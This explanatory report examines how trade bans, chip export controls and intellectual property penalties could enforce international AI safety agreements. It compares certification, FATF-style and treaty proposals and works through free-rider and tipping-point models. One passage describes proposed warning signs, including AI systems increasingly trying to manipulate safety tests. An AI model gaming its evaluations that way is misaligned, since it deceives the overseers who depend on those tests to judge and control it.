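# Using trade and intellectual property rules to enforce AI safety agreements

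## What does it mean to tie trade to an AI safety agreement?

An AI safety agreement is a deal in which governments promise to limit or supervise the building of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. The worry is that someone could use such a system to cause large-scale harm, or that its makers could lose control of it. Linkage means making a benefit in one field, such as trade, depend on conduct in another, such as AI safety. Countries that linked the two would threaten non-members and violators with the loss of foreign customers, advanced chips, dealings with foreign banks, or protection for their patents and copyrights. Governments have used linkage to protect the ozone layer, spread patent law and fight money laundering. They have not used it to enforce an AI safety agreement, because no binding agreement on frontier models exists.

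*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Above some threshold, developers would have to accept outside scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on their security. The thresholds proposed for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a ten-thousandfold difference. The paper recommends a treaty that would let a network of government safety institutes pause development when the risk is too high. Governments know that these measures would cost their developers time and money.

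### Why a country might stay out

Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to adopt a safety rule. To use invented numbers, a country that adopts the rule loses 3 units, but its adoption makes all ten countries safer, which is worth 1 unit to each. If all ten adopt the rule, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. But a country that stays out while the other nine adopt gets 9 and loses nothing. However many others join, a country loses 3 by adopting the rule and gets only 1 back. So each government stays out, and all ten end up with 0 instead of 7.

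Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from the safety that others' compliance provides without complying oneself. Persuading governments that the rule makes them safer does little to prevent it, because every government in the example already agrees. A trade loss worth more than 2 would make complying the better choice.

Frontier AI is more complicated than this, partly because an outsider may not only benefit from other countries' safety measures but also pull ahead of the countries that slowed down. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers give competitive pressure between states as a reason for preferring international rules to domestic ones. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September 2026 that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry of the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. On another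 occasion that week, he said that China missed the industrial revolution and has no intention of missing this one, Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A trade threat has to outweigh the gain from pulling ahead as well as the cost of the safety rule.

Countries that stay out of an AI safety agreement may also have less safety to gain from other countries' restraint. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Anton Leicht said of AI companies that if even one major developer defects from an agreed slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk". If the same holds for countries, a coalition without the United States or China would do little to protect either its members or the holdout. A holdout that believed in the danger and trusted the others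 to keep their word would then have good reason to join once the others had, because its own participation would make it safe. Trade pressure would matter mainly for governments that did not believe in the danger or did not trust the others.

Some governments doubt the danger. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Singer attributed this partly to opposition to any American containment of China's economy, and thought the position might change once Chinese companies saw dangerous behavior in their own models. There is doubt outside China too. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the American president warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while his Chinese counterpart called for AI to remain under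 human control. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated is not strictly free riding, because it does not think it benefits from other countries' efforts. The threat of losing trade might still persuade it to comply, but it would be doing so to avoid a penalty rather than to contribute to something it wants.

### Staying out and cheating

Non-participation means never joining an agreement, which breaks no promise. Non-compliance means joining and then breaking the rules, for example by secretly training a forbidden model. A remedy for one can make the other worse. If a treaty punishes violators severely but does nothing to countries that never joined (non-parties), an undecided government has a reason to stay out.

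Most experience with enforcing security treaties involves countries that had joined them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports of sensitive technology. Iran had accepted duties under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear program in 2002, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found it in violation, the agency reported it to the UN Security Council, and sanctions followed. Syria lost some of its rights and privileges under the Chemical Weapons Convention after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union, a member, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it.

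As the Soviet case shows, catching a member that cheats takes verification, whereas anyone can identify non-parties from the treaty's membership list. Trade measures against non-parties also have a weaker legal basis, because members can accept penalties written into the treaty as a condition of joining, while non-parties have not consented to any.

In 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, according to IAEA reports, then reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified. A penalty gives a country no reason to comply if it applies whether or not the country does so.

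### What a coalition can withhold

Here, "the coalition" means the countries that have joined an agreement and apply its trade measures. The most direct measure is to refuse imports. Under an import condition, members admit a product, such as a chatbot subscription or a car with an AI model running in it, only if its country of origin meets the safety standard. An outside country that doesn't meet the standard loses market access, which covers whether and on what terms it can sell goods or services in another country.

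Import conditions can conflict with the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), through which more than 160 members set the rules of world trade. These agreements cap tariffs and, with exceptions, forbid members to treat one another's goods unequally. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint. If it wins and the loser does not comply, it can ask for permission to retaliate.

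The best-known trade measure against countries outside a treaty is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every country has since joined, though it is harder to tell how much the trade ban contributed to that.

A coalition can also impose an export condition, selling inputs, especially AI chips, only to countries that meet the standard. This works best where a few suppliers make something that others cannot easily replace, and computing hardware comes close. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find and count it, and suppliers can keep it from a particular buyer.

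Finance is a less direct way to put pressure on countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It assesses countries against these standards and publishes a grey list and a more severe black list of those with weak controls. Banks and governments treat business with a listed country as riskier, which puts pressure on that country even though the FATF cannot fine anyone. An AI version might list countries with poor oversight of frontier models and let investors decide how to respond.

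### Duty, penalty and reward in intellectual property

Intellectual property is unusual because an agreement can demand it and members can also withhold it.

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is a well-known precedent for making trade benefits conditional on accepting other rules. It took effect when the WTO was founded in 1995 and requires every member to give patents, copyrights and trademarks a minimum level of protection. A country could not take the trade benefits of membership and decline these rules. An AI agreement built the same way would make trade benefits conditional on accepting safety rules instead.

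As a penalty, the coalition would suspend the intellectual property rights of the target country's companies, so that firms in member countries could copy their inventions or software without paying. Unlike a tariff, which raises prices in the country that imposes it, free copying may lower them. Trade lawyers call a version of this cross-retaliation, in which a country suspends its obligations in one field of trade law, such as patents, in response to a breach in another.

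Members could reward countries that join by licensing them technology that outsiders cannot get, such as chip designs or capable models. Weapons treaties already do something similar. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban does the same for peaceful chemistry. They suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI. However, private companies own most of this technology, so a government that promises it to other countries must first buy it or force the companies to share it.

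### Conditions, club benefits and sanctions

A license available only to countries that join an agreement is a club benefit, while a penalty takes away something an outsider already had. Whether withholding chips counts as a penalty depends on the starting point. If a country can buy any chip it likes today, cutting it off is a penalty. If it already faces restrictions, lifting them for members looks more like a reward, even though the outsider ends up without chips in both cases. The difference matters politically because governments resent losing what they have more than they resent missing what they never had.

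A trade condition also differs from a sanction aimed at a rival. A measure is more likely to be a condition if the target can end it by meeting the safety standard, and if it applies to every country that fails the standard, including allies.

Current US limits on chip sales to China fail the first of these. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced chip that China can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He mentioned no safety standard that China could adopt to get better chips.

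If the United States already withholds its best chips because of its rivalry with China, it has less left to withhold to enforce a safety agreement. It would also have to convince China that meeting a safety standard would get the restrictions lifted. Suspicion is already high. Before the September 2026 talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, disagreed with advocates of linkage and argued that the talks must be kept separate from the economic contest because "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Her advice suits her modest aim for those talks, which was for each side to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it. It does not settle how a treaty with burdensome duties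 would keep in countries that would rather stay out.

### What there is to enforce in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies, reviewed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He found nothing in it that legally compels the signatories to act or alters their commercial incentives. They "believe" that each company "should" set up four layers of controls and audits, and the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

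*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 4 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the companies have since agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The accord is now firmer than what Martin read in October, but it is still a set of promises by American companies to their own government, and no foreign country can join or break it.

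The United States and China have mostly just talked about AI safety. The two presidents agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's official account had one line on the subject (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent added that both leaders want humans involved in any major military action, which is a narrower issue than the safety of frontier models.

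Other governments have gone further in their statements and declarations. In September the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It urges UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Days later Balakrishnan raised the idea of a UN framework convention, a broad treaty of principles to which states could add detailed rules later, and Türkiye's president made a similar appeal. On November 9 nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed it.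 The declaration commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognize. It allows for "clear incentives" to put safety first, but attaches no trade consequence to staying out.

The Council of Europe adopted a treaty in 2024 on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed another to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Neither treaty is a binding agreement on the safety of frontier models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's imports from the other await a decision. Bessent reported no link between those cuts and AI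 safety.

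## What has been proposed for AI?

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by a group of academics and two Microsoft employees, set out one of the first detailed plans for linkage in AI. It proposed that governments create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to judge whether each country's own regulation of AI meets an international standard. This is called jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would not certify companies or individual models.

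The founding countries would first agree on minimum standards. Each would then write them into law, and its regulator would apply them to companies. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, developers would need a license to train a model with more than about 10^24 operations, and operators would need one for any data center with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. The IAIO would check whether each country had passed the laws and could enforce them. Members would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to countries without one.

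The supply-chain rule goes further than an ordinary import ban. Suppose a German carmaker installs a voice assistant from an uncertified country. Other members would have to refuse the cars even if Germany had a certificate, so the carmaker would have a reason to find another supplier. Customs officers would struggle to identify the banned cars because they can't see which model runs a voice assistant. If the rule also covers products that AI helped to design, parts such as the seats could break it too. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that governments would have to adapt their trade controls to it.

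These measures apply to any country that lacks a certificate, even if it hasn't been found guilty of anything. A country that never applied faces the same ban as one that lost its certificate by cheating. Either can end the ban by bringing its regulation up to standard and getting certified. A government that lacks expert regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

The plan excludes AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues thought that arms control would take longer, and that the serious risks would appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development happens. But a government could keep its certificate and its export markets while its military trained a model that no company could get a license for.

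Governments would probably also fight over who runs the IAIO. The great powers all want planes to be safe, but their interests in AI differ, and some might use monitoring to learn a rival's secrets. One suggestion is to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting the organization with "just a few major players" and letting the trade rules draw in the rest.

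### Making enforcement a condition of membership

In the basic plan, each member decides for itself whether to enact the trade bans. This creates a second free-rider problem, because each member would rather leave the bans to the others. Every member benefits when outsiders come under pressure to join, but a member that enforces the bans loses imports and annoys a trading partner.

Trager and colleagues therefore offer a stronger version, in which the IAIO certifies a country only if its law contains the trade bans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member buys $2 billion of AI products a year from an uncertified country and sells $20 billion to other members. Under the basic plan, the member can keep buying, and the others have to decide whether to punish it, which would reduce their own trade too. Under the stronger version, a member that keeps buying loses its certificate, and the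 other members' laws then bar its products. It would be giving up $20 billion in sales to keep $2 billion in purchases. Enforcement becomes the default, and a government that wants to avoid it has to persuade the others to change the rules.

The IAIO would still have to withdraw the certificate, which could be a hard decision if the member is powerful. Trager and colleagues also accept that the stronger version would take more political will to launch. They suggest giving countries some time before the requirement applies, and say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation.

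Trager and colleagues also warn that a single key state's exit could set off a cascade of departures. If the United States gave up its certificate, every remaining member would have to bar products that contain American AI. Some might leave rather than do that, and each departure would make membership worth less to the rest. After such a cascade, they write, the agreement would fall back to its weaker version, "if it survived at all".

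For the same reason, the stronger version would be hard to start without the largest AI producers. If the Paris Declaration, which neither the United States nor China signed, had contained this rule, France, Japan and the United Kingdom would have had to stop importing anything that runs on an American or Chinese model until those two countries obtained certificates.

### What the plan borrows from aviation

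Countries already do something like this with airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves penalties to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards. If one does not, the agency can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. According to Trager and colleagues, China and the European Union have related policies. China, for example, accepts foreign flight crew licenses only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country whose airlines want to fly to the biggest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

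An American ban can cover all of a country's airlines, including the careful ones, which gives those airlines a reason to press their government for better regulation. A country can also act without waiting for an international vote. In 2015, after a charter flight from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort's airport. Other countries may follow, and ICAO may investigate and propose improvements, which gives the affected country a way to win back confidence.

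Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits its member states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fall short.

Banning an unsafe foreign airline protects people in the United States even if the foreign government changes nothing, because the airline mainly endangers its passengers and the people under its flight paths. But refusing to import a foreign AI developer's products may not make a country any safer if the developer loses control of a frontier model or someone uses the model to design a pathogen. An import ban on AI therefore has to work mostly by changing the other country's policy.

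Trager and colleagues support linkage more generally by citing a 2022 study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and others. They take it to show that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may be more willing to attach penalties to agreements they already intend to keep.

### Judging results, as the FATF does

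Shlomit Wagman chaired the FATF's risk group and headed Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argued that financial regulation is a better model for governing AI than nuclear arms control. She wrote that nuclear weapons were state programs with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Banks also compete across borders, and no single bank can contain the risks of illicit finance.

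Under her proposal, countries would start with commitments on risks that nearly everyone recognizes and turn those commitments into criteria about results. She would avoid prescribing technical procedures because she expects those to be obsolete within months. Panels of independent experts from government and industry would judge whether companies and countries meet the criteria. Those that did would gain "trust, market access, and cooperation", and the rest would face escalating costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a broader coalition, such as the G20, to apply the pressure.

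Criteria about results are harder to verify than computation thresholds. Anyone with the right records can check whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations, although that threshold becomes less meaningful each year as developers learn to do more with the same computation. A criterion such as "developers can reliably shut down their models" would stay relevant longer, but experts could disagree about whether a country meets it, and a country facing penalties would dispute the finding.

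Escalating penalties would allow a more measured response than an IAIO certificate, which a country either has or lacks. A panel could begin with a warning, much as the FATF has a grey list as well as a black one. But Wagman does not say what the penalties would be or who would impose them. She says the FATF framework changed behavior "at scale", though she helped to run it.

In her second article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) focuses more on cheating. She proposed in September that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research on their own or making increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before it arrived. She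 does not think perfect verification is possible. The aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

### Certifying the service instead of the country

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is making work cheap to do, while checking it still takes scarce human time. Companies, and countries that compete with one another, therefore have an incentive to use AI systems that nobody has properly checked. The paper proposes an "economic entente" of democracies that would open its markets only to those that meet verifiable safety standards. "Digital border measures" would keep out uncertified "agentic services", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

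Sellers would supply cryptographic records that show which version of a model ran and what it did. An importing country could check these records automatically, without relying on another government's word. If the technology works, it would help customs officers identify which model is in a car.

The entente would apparently certify services, whereas the IAIO would certify countries. Under the entente, a company outside the coalition could sell a well-documented assistant abroad while the same company, or another in its country, trained something dangerous for use at home. Trager and colleagues' plan avoids this by penalizing all of a country's AI exporters, including careful ones, if the country's regulation is lax.

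Catalini and colleagues also call slowing automation "a futile goal". Their entente would favor AI that someone has checked, but it could not enforce an agreement to pause unless its members added a limit on capabilities. They give the entente only a few paragraphs and do not say who would certify AI services or how a rejected service could regain access.

They prefer import controls to export controls because they think restrictions on computing hardware have gained time but cannot last, since developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are also already in circulation.

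### Chips for members only

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten human extinction if anyone built it soon. They have drafted a treaty to prevent that, which relies on controlling hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also require inspection of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

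The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, to address the objection that developers need less computation every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. They fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at that rate.

Only members could own or operate the AI chips and chip factories that might otherwise lead to superintelligence. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking, but not to anyone else. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need approval from the treaty's Executive Council, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

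Non-members would also need special authorization to buy other advanced chips. These are defined as any chips made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so the coalition could put pressure on a non-member's electronics industry as well as its AI development. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too.

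The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. The draft therefore assumes that the two countries whose participation matters most have already joined, and its restrictions on non-members are meant for other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition that includes both could attract nearly all other states, with economic sanctions as an option for those reluctant to join.

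A separate procedure covers members suspected of cheating. A member with a concern about another notifies that member, which must respond with a clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can find a violation and then require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each apparently block a finding against itself.

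Except in emergencies, members would also try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans before resorting to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. They could take these actions against any country, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to possess chips without provoking such a response as a "positive incentive to join", though a government outside the treaty might well call it a threat.

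A non-member could get chips by joining and accepting inspections. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions.

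### Export bans without a treaty

Some members of the US Congress would restrict exports without waiting for an agreement. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the halt "a reasonable pause".

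The U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would keep its moratorium on AI data centers in place until Congress passed laws to require government review and approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth that AI creates. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs and do not raise consumers' electricity bills.

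From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary would also have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws. The bill names nobody else to decide which laws are comparable, so the Secretary would presumably decide. A country could end the ban by passing such laws.

Foreign governments would have to match laws that the United States itself has not passed, and it is hard to think of a country that would qualify on the first day. The ban would therefore apply to allies and rivals alike. A country with strict safety rules might also fail to qualify because its data centers did not create union jobs, which has little to do with whether its AI is dangerous.

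In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The summary does not say which countries would face export controls, who would decide, or how a country could get them lifted. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

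Both bills would restrain US developers before other countries had agreed to do the same. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The earlier bill's findings cite the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as willing to support a slowdown or pause if other countries joined. Export controls would partly address the objection by making it harder for foreign developers to catch up in the meantime. Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the September bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

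### The proposals compared

Most of these proposals apply the same test to countries that stay out of an agreement and countries that join but break it. Scher and colleagues distinguish the two most clearly, proposing a chip ban for non-members and a disputes procedure for members. The two bills don't create an international agreement, so they can only target countries for lacking certain laws or for what their developers build.

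| Proposal | Who judges | What triggers the measure | What a country loses | How it gets in or back in | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The IAIO | Lack of a certificate | AI sales to members; possibly chips and other inputs | Brings its regulation up to standard and gets certified | Non-participation and violations |
| Wagman | Independent expert panels | Failure to meet agreed criteria | Market access and cooperation; other costs left open | Meets the criteria | Non-participation and violations; mainly violations in the September article |
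| Catalini and colleagues | Left open | Lack of certification for a service | Sales of that service to member countries | Seller proves that the service meets the standard | Unverified services, whatever their home country's policy |
| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council of the United States and China | Non-membership, a violation, or work toward superintelligence | Chips and chip-making machines; then other trade, with force as a last resort | Joins and accepts inspections; a violator stops and lets the coalition verify it | Non-participation through the chip ban; violations through sanctions |
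| U.S. Senate, data center bill | Presumably the US Commerce Secretary | Lack of laws comparable to those the bill requires of Congress | American hardware for large-scale AI | Passes comparable laws | Countries without such laws (closest to non-participation) |
| Sanders and Casar, superintelligence bill | Left open | Left open | Whatever exports the US government decides to control | Left open | Development of superintelligence anywhere |

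## When does a trade threat make joining worthwhile?

Most of the proposals above rely on the fear of losing trade to bring in reluctant countries. How much an outsider loses depends on how many others have joined, because a refusal to trade by two or three countries rarely hurts much. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, has been modeling this problem since the 1990s. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) presents a model simple enough to work through by hand.

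### Ten countries and a trade ban

In the earlier example of ten countries, adopting the safety rule costs a country 3 and is worth 1 to each of the ten. Suppose also that each pair of countries trades and each side gains 0.5, so a country that trades with all nine others gains 4.5. Countries that join the agreement adopt the rule and stop trading with countries outside it, which continue to trade with one another.

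Suppose *k* other countries have already joined. A country that joins them gets *k* + 1 in safety, gives up 3, and gains 0.5*k* from trading with the other members. If it stays out, it gets *k* in safety and gains 0.5 × (9 − *k*) from trading with the other outsiders. Its total from joining minus its total from staying out is *k* − 6.5.

| Others already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
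|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 11.5 | 9 | 2.5 |

Each country does better outside the agreement until seven others have joined. From then on, every remaining country gains by joining. Each new member makes joining more attractive because it adds to the partners a country can trade with as a member and reduces the number it can trade with as an outsider.

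In Barrett and Dannenberg's general formula, the threshold is half the number of other countries, plus the gain from free riding divided by twice the trade gain per pair. Here that is 4.5 + 2 ÷ 1 = 6.5. So however valuable trade is, joining is worthwhile only if more than half of the other countries have joined. If trade is worth too little, joining is never worthwhile. In this example, if the trade gain were below about 0.22 per pair, the last outsider would be better off alone even if all nine others refused to trade with it.

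With a gain of 0.5, there are two stable outcomes. Either every country joins and each gets 11.5, or none joins and each gets 4.5. In both cases, no country wants to switch alone, and none loses any trade. The danger is that only a few countries join. Trade then stops between them and the rest, and the members would be better off leaving.

### Getting the first eight to sign

A treaty can avoid this danger by taking effect only when eight countries have signed. Until then the signatories have no obligations, so they lose nothing by signing early. When the eighth signs, each member's payoff rises from 4.5 to 8.5, and the two remaining countries each have a reason to join. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) points out that many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications. For a treaty with a trade ban, the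 minimum can be based on the tipping point.

Such a clause would also make Trager and colleagues' stronger plan easier to start without the largest AI producers. Other countries could sign now and begin the bans only once enough large producers had also signed.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on German students, who played for money in groups of five. The groups could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, or link the two. In some sessions, a single vote was enough to link them. In others, linking them took enough votes to reach the tipping point, and those who voted to link had to contribute. The students saw only colored cards and payoff tables, with no mention of trade or treaties.

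When the gains from trade were low and linkage needed only one vote, all 20 groups of students tried it, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. When linkage needed four votes out of five, 15 of the 20 groups tried it and succeeded. In 15 of the 18 cases where groups without this four-vote minimum failed to coordinate, they either kept failing or gave up on linkage. But the minimum also caused delay. With low trade gains, only 40 percent of groups adopted linkage at the first opportunity, and five never did, although voting for it could not have left anyone worse off. Governments have more at stake than students and more time to think, but they also have to persuade legislatures and deal with rivals they distrust.

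### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus proposed a gentler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, so customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon was emitted in making each product. An AI club could likewise tax all imports from a non-member, including steel and clothing, which would put far more trade at risk than a ban on its chatbots.

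Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton. He found that a small tariff could support a modest commitment, but not a very expensive one. Without a tariff, no coalition that made deep emissions cuts was stable. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to get every region to join. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff.

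These results depend on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus supposed that all countries would agree in advance to let the club impose its tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg object that such a promise isn't credible, because governments keep their own tariffs low only as long as others do the same. Retaliation makes membership less attractive, since members lose export markets too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, it also rules out the easiest case, in which each country would join no matter what the others did. The ten-country example already includes members' lost exports, because the ban stops trade in both directions.

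### Would the members carry out the threat?

Suppose nine countries have joined and one refuses, so the members ban trade with it. If the outsider gives in, trade resumes and each member gains 1 from its adoption of the rule. If it doesn't, each member loses 0.5. Treated as a single gamble, the ban is worth trying only if the chance that the outsider gives in is better than one in three. An outsider that could convince the members it would never give in might therefore escape the ban.

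In this example, bans by five of the nine members would be enough to make staying out the worse choice. Each member could reasonably think its own ban was unnecessary, so the temptation to leave the bans to others is strong. If five members did so, the threat would fail. Trager and colleagues would counter this temptation by making enforcement a condition of membership.

Harsher penalties don't necessarily make the threat stronger. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) wrote that "punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe". He also noted that a penalty can divide the countries that impose it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allows members to suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits, which would please other sellers and hurt buyers. Similarly, shutting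 out a major AI exporter would help members with their own AI companies and hurt those that only buy AI.

Threats are more believable when carrying them out is useful in itself. Barrett thinks this was true of the Montreal Protocol, whose trade ban would have kept production of the banned chemicals from moving to countries outside the treaty. The closest equivalent for AI is refusing to sell chips to a country that won't join, because this could slow its work on frontier models even if its policy never changed. A tariff on the country's clothing exports would not directly slow that work.

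### A prize for the only unrestricted developer

So far, an outsider gains only by avoiding the cost of the rule. But the last country outside an AI agreement would also be the only one free to build whatever it liked. If that position is worth an extra *R*, then with nine members the outsider gets 9 + *R* by staying out, compared with 11.5 by joining. Once *R* exceeds 2.5, even a complete trade ban by every other country fails to make it join.

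Leakage, or trade that escapes the restriction through smuggling, rerouting or substitutes, would greatly weaken the trade threat. If the outsider keeps half of its trade, its payoff from staying out rises by 2.25, and the margin in favor of joining falls from 2.5 to 0.25. Any prize worth more than 0.25 would then keep it out. If members also keep half of their trade with outsiders, the tipping point rises from seven others to all nine. The treaty could then safely take effect only when all ten countries had signed, so any one of them could block it.

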